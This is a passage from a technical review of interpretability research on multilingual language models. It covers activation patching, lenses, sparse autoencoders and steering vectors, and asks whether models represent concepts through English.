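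The mixture model can also use differences in script, tokens per word and subject matter to tell Russian text from English. Bayazit and colleagues varied the subject matter to check its effect. They also added languages that share a script or a family with others on the list, such as Ukrainian and Urdu, and the curves kept much the same shape. Script is therefore less likely to explain the overall pattern, but these checks do not show whether the model classified any given state by script or by language.

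Reducing the number of dimensions may cause a more serious error. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) tested a version of the mixture model on 21 models from five families. Anisotropy means that hidden states cluster in a narrow cone, with most of their variance in a few directions. In the larger BLOOM models, Qwen3 and SmolLM3, two of the thousand or more dimensions contained 98% of the variance at the layers where the languages seemed to mix most.

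They then trained a simple classifier to recognize the language of a state. Its accuracy was at chance with only the directions that the mixture model kept, and 96% to 99% with the discarded directions. The languages only appeared to have merged because the probe had discarded the information that distinguishes them.

Bayazit and colleagues use the same 98% cutoff, so a similar collapse could explain some of the early mixing they report, including Apertus's pivots to apparently unrelated languages. Holmström and colleagues did not test Apertus, however. A collapse would not explain why the mixture model favours the language of the question in later layers, since that requires the reduction to preserve information about the language.

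### Whole words in English, fragments elsewhere

The readings of both lenses also depend on the tokenizer. A whole-word token such as "flower" has its own row in the unembedding matrix, which can represent the word's meaning. The first fragment of a Russian word may begin many unrelated words, so its row cannot be specific to any of them. In the original Llama-2 word list, the English words were single tokens, while most of the Russian words were split into fragments.

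In the two-axis example, suppose that 花 had no token of its own and began with a fragment shared by four words with unrelated meanings. If the fragment's row were the average of those four words' vectors, its component for the concept of a flower would be 0.15 instead of 0.6. Its score for the hidden state (5, 0) would be 0.75 instead of 3.0. "Flower" would then lead by more than 40 to 1 instead of 4.5 to 1, with the same hidden state.

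*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) measured a related effect in models' final outputs. Models gave significantly more probability to strings stored as one token than they would have if the tokenizer had split those strings into several, and this effect grew during training. Most of the models were small and trained only on English, so the effect's size in multilingual models is uncertain.

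The scoring method can change how other languages compare with English, regardless of the model's internal language. First-token scoring can favour languages whose words are split into short fragments, whereas the whole-word scoring that Zhong and colleagues used penalizes them.

The effect of tokenization is also hard to separate from that of training data. *The Token Tax* (2025) notes that tokenizers tend to split words into more pieces in languages that are underrepresented in the training text. A language with little training data is therefore likely to look weak under the lens both because the model was trained on less of it and because its words are split into more pieces.

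Even so, tokenization cannot explain the whole English phase. When Llama-2 translated into Chinese, every Chinese answer was a single token, but English still came first. The tokenizer is a better explanation for differences between target languages, or between models with different vocabularies, than for the presence of English.

### What a sound replication should report

A replication should test the same hidden states with at least one decoding probe and one probe that does not use the vocabulary. It should report the original scores alongside any percentages calculated from them, and name the candidate languages, the token position and the relative depth of each layer. It could also track an unrelated English word of similar frequency as a control. If "house" rises as much as "flower", the lens output reflects a preference for English tokens rather than the concept.

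Researchers who use a fitted lens should report what text they fitted it on. They can fit one version on English and another on the target language, then refit each on new text in the same language to see how much variation to expect by chance. For a mixture model, they should report how many dimensions remain at each layer. Holmström and colleagues also recommend reporting the average cosine similarity between random hidden states, which was 0.99 in several of their models. To measure sharing, they prefer to keep all the dimensions and check how often a state's five nearest neighbours come from other languages. Across their 21 models, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.90 with how well skills learned in English carried over to other languages.

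Studies should report the number of tokens per word for every language, and give separate results for words that are single tokens in both English and the target language. Studies of Japanese and Chinese also need either a word list that excludes words written with shared characters or a third language with its own script.

None of these checks replaces an intervention such as activation patching. *Language Defaults Before Content* reports that, in Gemma 3, activation patching and the logit lens point to much the same layers.

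## Activation patching in word translation

In *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024), Dumas, Wendler and colleagues used activation patching to test whether a model represents a word's meaning separately from its language. Four of the five researchers had worked on the original logit-lens study.

### Swapping the last hidden state

The prompts have the same layout as in the original study, but with five solved word pairs instead of four. For example, the donor prompt might ask for the Italian translation of the German *Buch* ("book"), and the receiving prompt for the Chinese translation of the French *citron* ("lemon"). For each of 200 prompt pairs, the researchers ran Llama-2-7B on both prompts and patched the last token's hidden state from the donor run into the receiving run, separately at each of the 32 layers. The pairs covered 41 donor concepts and 38 receiving concepts.

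The model could now answer with either concept in either language. The team scored each possible answer by its first token, as in the original study, but accepted every translation in BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary, so *magasin*, *boutique* and *commerce* all counted as French for "shop". They excluded prompt pairs in which two of the tracked words could begin with the same token.

| Layer of the swap | Most probable answer | Concept comes from | Language comes from |
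|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 ("lemon" in Chinese) | Receiving prompt | Receiving prompt |
| 12–16 | *limone* ("lemon" in Italian) | Receiving prompt | Donor prompt |
| 17–31 | *libro* ("book" in Italian) | Donor prompt | Donor prompt |

The swap replaces the hidden state at only one position, so the later layers can still attend to the rest of the receiving prompt, including *citron* and the Chinese examples, and get from it what the donor state lacks. After a swap at layer 14, for instance, the model takes the concept "lemon" from the receiving prompt and outputs the Italian word for it. The donor state at that layer must therefore already specify Italian but not yet the concept of a book. Dumas and colleagues conclude that Llama-2 determines the output language first and the concept a few layers later.

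In the same model, the logit lens shows English words becoming probable around the middle layer. By then, the last hidden state already specifies the output language, so uncertainty about which language to write does not seem to explain why the model passes through English.

The researchers also examined what the last hidden state contains before layer 12. They used donor prompts with the usual layout but random words in random languages, so the model had no task to infer. Swapping in the last hidden state from these prompts at layers 0 to 11 did not reduce accuracy, so the state at those layers contains nothing specific to the translation. But when the donor prompt was nearly empty, accuracy fell from layer 4 onward. The researchers suggest that the early layers turn the final quotation mark into a marker for where the answer belongs, a marker that any prompt with the same layout can produce.

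### Independent or entangled

No swap at the last token produced "book" in Chinese. By the time the donor state contains the concept of a book, it also specifies Italian. This result fits two hypotheses about how the model represents words.

Under the independence hypothesis, a hidden state for concept C in language ℓ is a sum of two parts:

h(C, ℓ) = z(C) + z(ℓ)

In the simplest version of the independence hypothesis, language and concept lie in perpendicular subspaces, so the model can change the language without affecting the concept. Under the entanglement hypothesis, no such split exists. The model represents the German and French words for "book" as different items and needs a separate circuit for each direction of translation between two languages. Ten languages would require 90 of these circuits, whereas under independence the model would need only ten circuits for turning a concept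 into a word, one per output language.

Dumas and colleagues obtained "book" in Chinese by moving the swap to an earlier position in the prompt. They copied the hidden states of the last token of *Buch* over those of *citron* at a chosen layer and every later layer, because the concept reaches the final token gradually, over roughly layers 16 to 20. The most probable answer was "book" in Chinese when the swap began anywhere from layer 0 to layer 15. When it began later, the answer was "lemon" in Chinese, because information from *citron* had already reached the final token.

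The concept can therefore change while the language stays the same, and the swap at the final token had already shown that the language can change on its own. These results still do not rule out entangled representations, because a model with them could recognize the state as the German word *Buch* and apply its German-to-Chinese circuit.

### Averaging one concept over five languages

The decisive experiment used five donor prompts for the same concept. The words to translate were in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and the answers were in Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean. The researchers averaged the five hidden states at each layer and put the averages in place of the states for *citron*. If concept and language are independent, the average is

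(1/5) × sum of [z(C) + z(ℓi)] = z(C) + average of z(ℓi)

The concept is the same in all five states, so averaging preserves it fully and blends only the language parts. Under the entanglement hypothesis, the five states have no common term and their average is a mixture that no translation circuit is suited to process, so the probability of the correct Chinese word should fall.

Instead, it rose above the level for a single donor prompt. This rise is more informative than if the model had merely kept giving the right answer. Suppose the representations are entangled and each language stores "book" along its own axis, with a strength of 5. Averaging reduces the strength on each axis to 1. If that strength is the right answer's lead in logits, the odds in its favour fall from about 148 to 1 to less than 3 to 1. The model might still give the right answer, but with less confidence.

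Now suppose all the languages share the same concept axes. For four of the prompts, the scores are 5 for "book" and 1 for "notebook". For the fifth, the model misreads the word, and the scores are 2 and 4. The averages are 4.4 for "book" and 1.6 for "notebook", so the four correct readings outweigh the wrong one. Dumas and colleagues compare this to a majority vote.

The improvement depends on averaging over several languages. The team tested whether averaging might also help by smoothing out the effects of the solved examples in each prompt. They averaged the states for one German word over five German-to-Italian prompts with different examples, and the probability of the right answer did not rise. If the model misreads a German word, it will probably do so in all five prompts, so the average will contain the same mistake.

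Two weaknesses remain in the main test. Chinese was both one of the five input languages and the output language, so the average may have contained some trace of the Chinese word itself. The argument also assumes that entangled circuits would interfere with one another. If each circuit instead responded in proportion to its language's share of the average, five weak contributions to the same Chinese word could add up to a strong one. A rise would then be possible without a shared concept, though the model would need many parallel circuits that all produced the same output.

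### How well the sum holds

If hidden states are sums, it should be possible to edit them by arithmetic. Sándor (2025), in *Decomposing the activations of Large Language Models*, a student project at the Hungarian university ELTE, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with 123 concepts and 13 languages. After reproducing the three stages of the last-token swap, Sándor averaged hidden states over many concepts to get a vector for each output language, and over many languages to get a vector for each concept. Subtracting one language's vector and adding another's changed the language of the answer. Swapping concept vectors likewise changed the concept, and both edits could be made in a single run.

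This supports the sum but not the perpendicular subspaces. The vectors did not line up with any clear subspace, although the sample was small.

*Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much the sum leaves out. It divides up the variance among the hidden states of single words in NLLB-200, a dedicated translation model. The concept accounts for 44.7% and the language for 25.7%. The remaining 29.6%, which a simple sum misses, depends on the particular combination of the two. Averaging over languages discards most of that remainder, and the success of averaged states suggests that translating a common noun does not require it, though other tasks might.

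### The replication, model by model

Dumas and colleagues repeated the experiments in six other models, but not every experiment in every model.

| Model | Swap at the last token | Average over languages | Definition task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Three clear stages | Improves translation | Works |
| Llama-2-70B | Three stages | Improves translation | Not reported |
| Llama-3-8B | Smaller middle stage | Improves translation | Not reported |
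| Mistral-7B | Smaller middle stage | Improves translation | Not reported |
| Qwen-1.5-7B | Smaller middle stage | Improves translation | Not reported |
| Aya-23-8B | Not reported | Improves translation | Works |
| Gemma-2-2B | Not reported | Not reported | Works |

The averaging result is the most consistent. It holds in models trained mostly on English and in the more multilingual Aya-23. It is less clear that every model settles the language before the concept. In Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen, the receiving concept in the donor's language never becomes as probable as it does in Llama-2-7B. The researchers take this as a hint that these models work out the language and the concept in overlapping layers.

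*Getting More from Less* found no English in the middle layers of Qwen 1.5 with the logit lens, yet the model responds to patching much as Llama-2 does. Together, these results count against translation through English words, but the comparison is only suggestive because the two studies used different prompts.

The evidence for Gemma comes entirely from the definition task. The prompt for this task lists words with short definitions, such as "apple" with a description of a fruit with red, yellow or green skin, and ends with a new word. The team replaced that word's hidden states with those for another concept, averaged over several languages, and let the model write a definition. A separate language model then scored how similar this definition was to those in BabelNet.

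In Llama-2-7B, definitions written from patched states scored at least as well as those the model wrote when given the word directly. Averaging states over languages gave slightly better scores than using a word from one foreign language. Averages from translation prompts and from definition prompts scored about the same, which suggests that the model forms much the same concept for both tasks. The scores measure similarity of meaning, so a definition could score well and still contain a mistake. The Gemma results show that the model can use an averaged concept, but they do not show when it works out the language.

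The separation also appears when the concept comes from a picture. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) patched 32 attention heads, the components that move information between token positions, in a model that answers questions about images. The donor run had a different image and a question in a different language. In 82.0% of cases the model named the donor's shape, always in the language of the receiving question.

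### Shared concepts and English-leaning concepts

These experiments show that models share concepts between languages. They do not by themselves show that the shared concepts lean towards English.

The main translation experiments used no English in the donor or receiving prompts. An earlier version of the work, *How Do Llamas Process Multilingual Text?* (2024), also tracked the English words for both concepts in the model's output, but the model's answer was not in English at any of the three stages. This is not evidence against an internal English step, because the later layers convert whatever they receive into the language the prompt calls for. An English word in the middle layers would therefore not normally reach the output.

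Averaging cannot rule out translation through English either. Suppose the model has turned *Buch*, *libro* and 书 into the English word "book" by the middle layers. All the donor states would then contain "book", and averaging them would preserve it. The later layers would translate it into Chinese, and the experiment would succeed. In terms of the equation, z(C) would be the English word. Dumas and colleagues compared a shared code with separate codes for each language, and English could be the shared code.

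The researchers' choice of words makes a detour through English harder to detect. They drew most of the concepts from a list of 200 things that are easy to picture, and English has an ordinary word for each, so a detour would lose very little. They name the German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods and connected to nature, as the kind of concept they did not study. Like the difference between *wissen* and *kennen*, such a concept would make a better test, because a detour through English might reduce it to "solitude".

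Some of the sharing may not depend on English. *Do Monolingual Language Models Learn Cross-Lingual Universal Conceptual Representations?* took hidden states from a model trained on one language and inserted them into a separate model trained on another, with no learned conversion between them. The inserted states still pushed predictions towards related meanings, most strongly in the early and intermediate layers. The match was only partial, but it suggests that models can arrive at similar concepts without going through one central language.

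### How shared concepts develop in training

*When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein et al., 2026) compares English with other languages more directly. The study applied concept patching to 26 training checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model trained mainly on European languages. English made up 50% of the model's training data for the first 90% of training and 32.5% after that.

They also made the method more rigorous. Their 256 concept pairs came from a human-translated word list and included abstract nouns as well as nouns that can be pictured. They scored the whole word instead of its first token, since "organ" and "organizer" may share a first token. Most importantly, they averaged over languages that did not appear in the receiving prompt. To change the answer to a French-to-English prompt, for example, they averaged over 42 language pairs without French or English. This removes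 the problem of having Chinese among both the inputs and the answers.

For most language pairs, the patched translations were at least as accurate as ordinary ones at checkpoints throughout training. Shared concepts therefore seem to form early, with little sign of a long period in which each language has its own. Early in training, the model often copied the word instead of translating it, which Körner and other colleagues also found in *Copy First, Translate Later*.

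The output language mattered more than the input language. Patching improved answers most in English, then Chinese, then Russian. That is plausible, because the patch supplies the concept and the model only has to express it. A model trained on less Russian will do this less well in Russian, however good the concept is. But patching made results worse for the rarest nouns when the model translated from French or Spanish into English.

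#### Better translation or a different choice of meaning?

Körner and colleagues had native speakers examine the patched answers, and their findings make the improvement from averaging harder to interpret. The French *avocat* means both "lawyer" and "avocado". Without patching, the model translated it as "avocado", and with patching as "attorney", the answer on the list. Most other languages have separate words for the two, so an average over many languages keeps the meaning their words share and loses the other. With patching, the model also translated the French *tour* as "tower" instead of copying it into English.

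Some of the gain therefore comes from choosing the expected meaning rather than from translating better. The same effect may have contributed to the gains in Llama-2. This does not undermine the case for shared concepts, since averaging can only remove the "avocado" meaning if the languages represent "lawyer" in a common form. But it makes the size of the improvement a poor measure of how well the languages are aligned.

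Many of the remaining errors were close to the right concept, such as "dress" for "skirt" or "drink" for "liquor". In every setting the team examined, these partly correct answers outnumbered completely wrong ones.

#### English as the donor

To test whether English states work best, Körner and colleagues also took donor states from prompts in which the model only had to copy an English word. If the shared space consisted of English words, these states should be the best donors for any output language.

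In EuroLLM, when the answer was in English, the English donor was the best at first, but the average over other languages came close. When the answer was in Chinese or Russian, the English donor did no better than the average and sometimes did worse. This counts against a strong English bias in EuroLLM, but the comparison is uneven because the English donor was a single state, while the average covered dozens of language pairs, and averaging itself helps. A fairer test would compare English with other single languages.

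The team repeated the experiment with English answers in two larger models. In OLMo-2-7B, whose training text is mostly English, the English donor generally worked better than the average over other languages, especially early in training. The difference was much smaller in the more multilingual Apertus-8B, as it was in EuroLLM. All three models can use concepts averaged over other languages, so they all share concepts across languages. The advantage of English seems to vary with the training data, as Bayazit and colleagues also found when they compared OLMo-2 and Apertus using probes.

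Patching already worked at Apertus's first public checkpoint, after 210 billion tokens of training, so there is little evidence from Apertus about when the sharing begins. In OLMo-2, patching improved gradually, perhaps because the model's training data included text in other languages only by accident.

### The order of language and content in factual recall

Translation prompts name the concept, so the model only has to express it in another language, whereas a factual question also requires it to find the answer. Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, used patching to study factual questions in three multilingual models, with up to ten languages besides English. They kept only facts that the model already knew, and the donor prompt was always in English.

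In one experiment, the donor prompt was "France's capital is", and the receiving prompt was the Spanish for "The official language of France is". The model should answer *París*, in Spanish, if the copied state specifies only what to look up, and "French", in English, if it specifies only the language.

EuroLLM-9B produced the answer corresponding to *París* much more often than the one corresponding to "French". The rates were 42% and 3% for prompt pairs with Spanish, 62% and 9% with Russian, and 53% and 1% with Arabic. XGLM, an older multilingual model, showed the same pattern in most languages, but the two rates were nearly equal for Vietnamese and equal for Ukrainian. The last hidden state therefore tends to specify the relation, such as "capital of", before it specifies the language.

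A second experiment kept the relation and changed the country. The team copied the state from "France's capital is" into the Spanish prompt for the capital of Germany. EuroLLM gave the receiving prompt's answer in English, such as "Berlin", for 34% of the Spanish pairs, 64% of the Russian and 66% of the Arabic. It gave the donor prompt's answer in the receiving prompt's language for only about 5%. So at some layers the state contains an instruction like "name the capital, in English" that the model has not yet applied to a country.

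Fierro and colleagues point out that this reverses the order in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, where the language came before the concept. But "content" refers to different things in the two studies. In the translation experiments it is the concept, which is the answer, while here it is the relation, which is part of the question. Both translation prompts also had the same task, so patching between them could not show when the model identified that task. The results are compatible with a single order in which the model determines the task, then the output language and finally the answer. Fierro and colleagues suggest something similar when they describe the last hidden state as a function that the model builds and then applies, with translation as one example.

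The order may also depend on the architecture. In their third model, mT5, the relation and the language reached the last token at about the same layers. mT5 has a separate encoder that processes the whole question before a decoder starts generating. Fierro and colleagues suggest that the decoder does not need to collect the relation and the language in stages, because the encoder's finished output is available to it at every layer. In XGLM and EuroLLM, the representations of the question are still changing while the last token attends to them.

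The study gives only limited evidence about English. For some receiving languages, copying in the English state made the correct answer in that language more probable than it was without the swap. English may have produced a clearer version of the relation, but every donor prompt was in English, so the experiment cannot show whether a French or Russian donor would have had the same effect.

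## Patching and steering during sentence generation

The word-translation experiments test only one-word answers, so they can't show whether a model determines language and content in the same order when it writes a sentence. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Shenbin Qian and Yves Scherrer applied activation patching to whole sentences in Gemma-3-4B, then repeated the work in Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They describe three stages, in which the prompt's last hidden state first carries a signal to answer in English, then the content of the answer, and only much later the choice of a language such as Russian or Chinese. The order holds in all three models, but the patching results are weaker evidence that English is a default.

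### Copying a state from a good translation into a bad one

Qian and Scherrer searched collections of the same sentences in many languages for ones that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another. For example, Gemma might translate a sentence well from Hindi into English but badly from Kashmiri into Chinese. They copied the last hidden state from the good run into the bad run, one layer at a time, and let the model generate the translation. They made the swap only once, before the first word, so any change in the translation comes from a single vector.

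They built 22 contrasts of this kind. In seven, both directions have the same target language, so the swap cannot change the language and any gain must come from something else, such as better content. In nine, only the target differs, and in the other six, both source and target differ. Nine more contrasts use a four-option reading-comprehension test, where the model answered a question correctly in one language and wrongly in another.

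A successful swap could transfer the content of the sentence or only a general instruction such as "write English". The researchers compared four donors to tell these apart.

| Donor | What enters the bad run | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | The good run's state for the same sentence | Whether the state has any effect |
| Shuffled | A good run's state for a different sentence | If it works as well, the sentence's content is not the cause |
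| Mean | The average over all good runs, rescaled to normal length | If it works, the effect does not depend on any one sentence |
| Difference | The average good state minus the average bad state, added to the existing state | If it works, one direction is enough and the rest of the state can stay |

A state from the wrong sentence can still lead to a correct translation, because later layers can attend to the Kashmiri sentence in the rest of the prompt, as in the word-translation experiments.

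### English first, content one layer later

In six contrasts covering 980 sentences, the donor run was translating into English and the receiving run was translating into another language. Qian and Scherrer scored the output against the correct English translation with chrF++, which measures overlap in characters and words on a scale from 0 to 100. Swaps made before layer 15 of Gemma's 34 added less than two points. The table shows the gain at the next two layers.

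| Donor | Layer 15 | Layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | 8.0 | 28.5 |
| Shuffled | 7.8 | 28.5 |
| Mean | 5.8 | 31.8 |
| Difference | 6.7 | 29.4 |

All four donors have nearly the same effect, so the switch to English that the layer 16 state causes does not depend on the sentence. Between 68% and 94% of the outputs were in English, depending on the contrast.

The effects of the matched and shuffled donor states first diverge clearly at layer 17. In the seven contrasts with a shared target language, the matched state raised the score by 1.8 points, while the shuffled state lowered it by 2.4. At layer 16, their effects differed by only 0.4 points. The gain is small because the bad run's output was already in the right language. The drop from the shuffled state is better evidence that these states carry meaning, because a state without content could not have given the model the wrong meaning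 for the sentence.

Reading comprehension gives a sharper result. With the matched donor, accuracy rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17, while the shuffled and mean donors stayed near the 25% expected from guessing. The share of questions on which the patched and donor runs gave the same answer, right or wrong, rose from 30% to 80%. Because the answers are the letters A to D, which do not belong to any one language, the task confirms only the layer at which the content arrives. It cannot support Qian and Scherrer's claim that the English default comes before content in this task too.

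Donors aimed at most other languages changed the output language only from layers 22 to 24, and less often. At best, 44% of outputs switched from Khmer to Chinese, 12% from Nynorsk to Swedish and 8% from Ukrainian to Russian. Each layer estimate is the median among sentences that switched, so the estimate of layer 24 for the closely related pairs probably rests on few sentences. Later layers can still get the original target language from the prompt, which names it and includes five solved examples, so the low rates do not mean that the model has yet to choose a language.

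The logit lens provides good evidence for the late stage. When Gemma translated from English into Russian, Cyrillic tokens accounted for 5% to 10% of the lens's probability up to layer 23, 38% at layer 24 and 97% at layer 33. The probability of Chinese characters also rose at layer 24 when the target was Chinese.

The match is looser for the early stage. In translation from English into Nynorsk, the swap already has its full effect on the output language at layer 16, but English function words held only 1.2% of the probability there and did not peak until layer 22. The share of all Latin-script tokens follows the patching results more closely, rising from about 50% at layer 15 to 81% at layer 17, but these tokens include Nynorsk as well as English. Patching can therefore detect a signal before the lens can decode it as words.

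### Sparse features and the switch to English

Qian and Scherrer also asked whether a few identifiable components produce the switch. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that express a hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a large learned list. For Gemma, the list has about 262,000 features, of which 100 to 150 are active at a time.

At layer 13, the 50 most relevant features accounted for 80% of the direction that separates the good runs from the bad ones. At layers 15 and 16, where that direction switches the output to English, they accounted for only 48% and 54%. Removing the features linked to the original target language, adding those linked to English, or doing both produced English in at most 5% of outputs, the same as with no intervention. The ordinary donors switched 76% to 97% of outputs to English. A single direction can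 therefore control the output language even though no small set of these features reproduces it.

For closely related languages, by contrast, fifty features accounted for 91% to 95% of the direction between Nynorsk and Swedish or between Ukrainian and Russian, but changing them did not change the output language. We can infer little about the features from this failure, because even the full matched state switched only 6% to 7% of outputs at these layers.

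The features also provide another test of the order. The researchers removed from each donor state the features that were active in fewer than 90% of the sentences in its contrast, leaving mostly what the sentences had in common. This improved the English translation by 4.6 points at layer 16, but made it 3.6 points worse at layer 17 and 18.5 points worse at layer 28. Removing the same amount of randomly chosen features gave worse translations than this at every layer, so the result depends on which features they removed. The part of the state that is specific to one sentence makes the translation worse at layer 16 and better from layer 17 onward.

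### The same order in Qwen and Llama

| | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 34 | 32 | 32 |
| Switch to English | Layer 16 (47% of depth) | Layer 18 (56%) | Layer 13 (41%) |
| Content | Layer 17 (50%) | Layer 19 (59%) | Layer 14 (44%) |
| Specific non-English target | Layer 24 (71%) | Layer 28 (88%) | Layer 24 (75%) |
| Matched minus shuffled at the English switch | −0.02 points | +0.95 | +0.74 |
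| Matched minus shuffled when content arrives | +4.43 points | +3.63 | +2.06 |
| Final reading accuracy, matched / shuffled | 87% / 27% | 99% / 25% | 98% / 23% |

Content comes one layer after the English switch in every model, although the depth varies. The separation is less clear in Llama, where the switch builds up from layer 10 to layer 13. At layer 13, the matched donor already has a statistically significant advantage, but it is only 0.74 points, compared with a total effect of 46.6 points.

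The feature results transfer less well to Qwen and Llama. The autoencoders reconstruct 90% to 96% of the hidden state in Gemma, but only 45% to 73% in Qwen and 26% to 55% in Llama. Changing the features also failed to produce English in Qwen. The researchers did not run the test in Llama because they considered the reconstruction too poor.

### Is English a default?

The switch at layer 16 does not test whether English is a default, meaning that the model prepares to answer in English unless something in the prompt overrides it. In all six contrasts, the donor was translating into English and its prompt ended with the word "English" and a colon, so the copied state may contain that instruction rather than a default. In addition, 500 of the 980 sentences come from a single contrast, in which the donor translated from Hindi into English and the receiving run translated from Kashmiri into Chinese.

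The output also switched early in the one contrast where the donor was translating into German, at about the same layers as for English. In an appendix, Qian and Scherrer therefore describe the signal as a default to English and other well-resourced Latin-script languages. This fits Dumas and colleagues' result from Llama-2, where they could change the output language to Italian several layers before the concept transferred. How early a language can be transferred may depend on its script or on how well the model has learned it.

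The model was also translating badly in the receiving runs, so the intended language may have been easy to override. When the intended language was Kashmiri, which Gemma writes very poorly, donors aimed at other languages determined the output language from layer 17 onward, regardless of which donor sentence was used.

A donor aimed at Russian that made the model answer in English would be direct evidence for a default. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, came closer by removing language information instead of copying it. For Qwen3.5-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, Srivastav collected hidden states for 20,000 pairs of English and Chinese sentences and found the direction d that best separates the two languages at each layer. The intervention removes a state's position along that direction, measured from the average state m:

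h′ = h − ((h − m) · d) d

With Chinese prompts, removing the direction at the final layer reduced the share of Chinese characters in the output from 89% to 18% in Qwen and from 93% to 26% in Llama, and the models mostly wrote English instead. This is better evidence for a default, but in Qwen the effect appeared only at the final layer, not in the early or middle layers, whereas Qian and Scherrer's switch happens near the middle. The final layer is also fragile, since adding a vector there often made both models repeat themselves.

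The formula places the state at the average of the English and Chinese sentences rather than removing language from it, so the experiment shows that a state halfway between the two languages tends to produce English. A bias toward English in the unembedding matrix could be enough to cause this. In the two-axis example from the Llama-2 experiments, a state with no language component favours "flower" over 花 by 4.5 to 1, even though the model has not written an English word into it. Srivastav similarly suggests that training mostly on English biases the unembedding matrix and that the model needs an active signal to produce Chinese.

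Steering was also asymmetrical. In Qwen, the language direction could turn English output into Chinese from layer 17 onward, but it was less effective at layer 12. Steering from Chinese to English did not have this limitation. Random vectors of the same length had little effect, producing 2.7% Chinese characters at layer 18, compared with 99.4% for the language direction.

### Steering sentences towards a topic

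Schut and colleagues tested whether English has a special role in choosing the content of a sentence. They used open-ended prompts such as "She took a", which could continue with "bus" or "walk", and tried to make the model use a particular word. Their dataset covers 72 words in English, Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, with ten prompts and ten example sentences per word in each language. GPT-4o wrote the text and native speakers corrected it.

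To steer towards "love", they subtracted the average hidden state for sentences about hate from the average for sentences about love. Words without an obvious opposite, such as "thermodynamics", had a general set of sentences as the contrast. The researchers then added the resulting vector to the model's hidden states:

h′ = h + 5 × (average state for "love" − average state for "hate")

A second vector, with a weight of 10, pushed the output towards the intended language. An attempt counted as successful if the sentence contained the target word and did not break down into stuttering or incoherence.

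In Aya-23-35B, Llama-3.1-70B, Mixtral-8x22B and Gemma-2-27B, topic vectors computed from English sentences generally worked best, even compared with vectors computed in the output language. For example, an English "animal" vector was usually better than a Dutch one at producing a Dutch sentence about an animal. Schut and colleagues argue that vectors from all languages would work about equally well if the models used a universal concept space, and that the models therefore choose topic words in a space centred on English.

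However, the vectors were not specific to English. Vectors for the same topic in different languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and adding a language vector brought them closer together. Wu and colleagues found a smaller advantage for English, or none, when they steered the sentiment of Spanish and Chinese text in Llama 3. For Spanish text, the English words "good" and "bad" worked about as well as *bueno* and *malo*.

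### Why English vectors may work better

A steering vector captures the differences between the two sets of examples used to build it, including accidental ones. English vectors could therefore work better because they contain fewer irrelevant differences, even if the direction that produces the intended effect is not specific to any language.

Suppose that each language's vector for a topic has a shared part of length 1 and an irrelevant part that is perpendicular to the shared part and to other languages' irrelevant parts. If the irrelevant part has length 0.5 in both Dutch and French, the cosine between their vectors is 1 / 1.25, or 0.8, which is about what Schut and colleagues measured. Suppose also that the irrelevant part has a length of only 0.3 in English. The table shows the effect of adding a vector of total length 5.

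| Vector | Movement along the shared direction | Irrelevant movement |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| Dutch or French | 4.5 | 2.2 |

The English vector moves the model's activations slightly further in the right direction than the Dutch vector does, and about a third less in irrelevant directions. Irrelevant movement might make the output incoherent. The English vector would therefore work better for Dutch sentences than the Dutch vector, even though the shared direction contains nothing specific to English.

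The example words and their tokenization both give reason to expect some difference of this kind. All the English examples for "land" use that one word, while the French ones use seven forms, including *atterrir* ("to land"), *campagne* ("countryside") and *territoire* ("territory"). The French vector therefore averages over several meanings. This imbalance does not always favour English, since the English examples for "computer" use six words and the Dutch ones only *computer*. But in all four models, English words also consist of fewer tokens than words in the other four languages, so the model has fewer tokens to combine before it can represent the word.

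The choice of layers may also have favoured English. Schut and colleagues tried the topic vectors at every fifth layer and reported results for the best layers. English vectors were the least sensitive to the choice of layer, so they were more likely to work at one of the layers tested. This could be because the model's space is centred on English or because the English vectors were cleaner.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) supports the link between clean examples and successful steering. Across 36 behaviours in a chat version of Llama-2-7B, vectors worked more reliably when the differences between individual examples pointed in similar directions and when the two sets of examples were well separated. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no relationship between the size of the average difference and the quality of steering across 50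 behaviours. Both results can be true, because a large average difference helps little if the examples vary even more. Braun did not compare languages, so whether the findings apply to English vectors remains a hypothesis.

Averaging steering vectors from several languages should preserve what they share and reduce the rest. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, steering four models towards idioms, metaphors, irony and sarcasm in six languages. They gave all the vectors the same length before scaling them for each model. The average of the other languages' vectors matched or beat the output language's own vector in 15 of 24 combinations of model and language. Removing the shared part from a language's own vector made it steer worse in all 24.

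English had no obvious special role in these results. In Qwen3-8B, vectors from Bengali raised the share of figurative text in other languages by an average of 18.9 percentage points, although vectors from other languages did not help when the model wrote in Bengali. The Bengali result also counts against a simple version of the clean-vector explanation, that the languages a model knows best always produce the best vectors. However, the examples came from different datasets in each language, and Liu, Zhan and colleagues note that their vectors may capture genre and wording as well as figurative meaning.

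*Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compared two directions for steering sentiment, one based on word lists in several languages and the other on an English list. In Gemma 3, the multilingual direction consistently worked better for languages with less training data, such as Icelandic, while the two were about equally effective for English output. If the model determined sentiment in an English space, adding other languages to the list should not have helped.

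### Locating and blending facts

Schut and colleagues also studied how models recall capital cities, using causal tracing. They added noise to the name of the country until the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored one hidden state at a time from the undisturbed run. The importance of a state is the probability it recovers:

effect = P(correct city after restoring the state) − P(correct city with noise)

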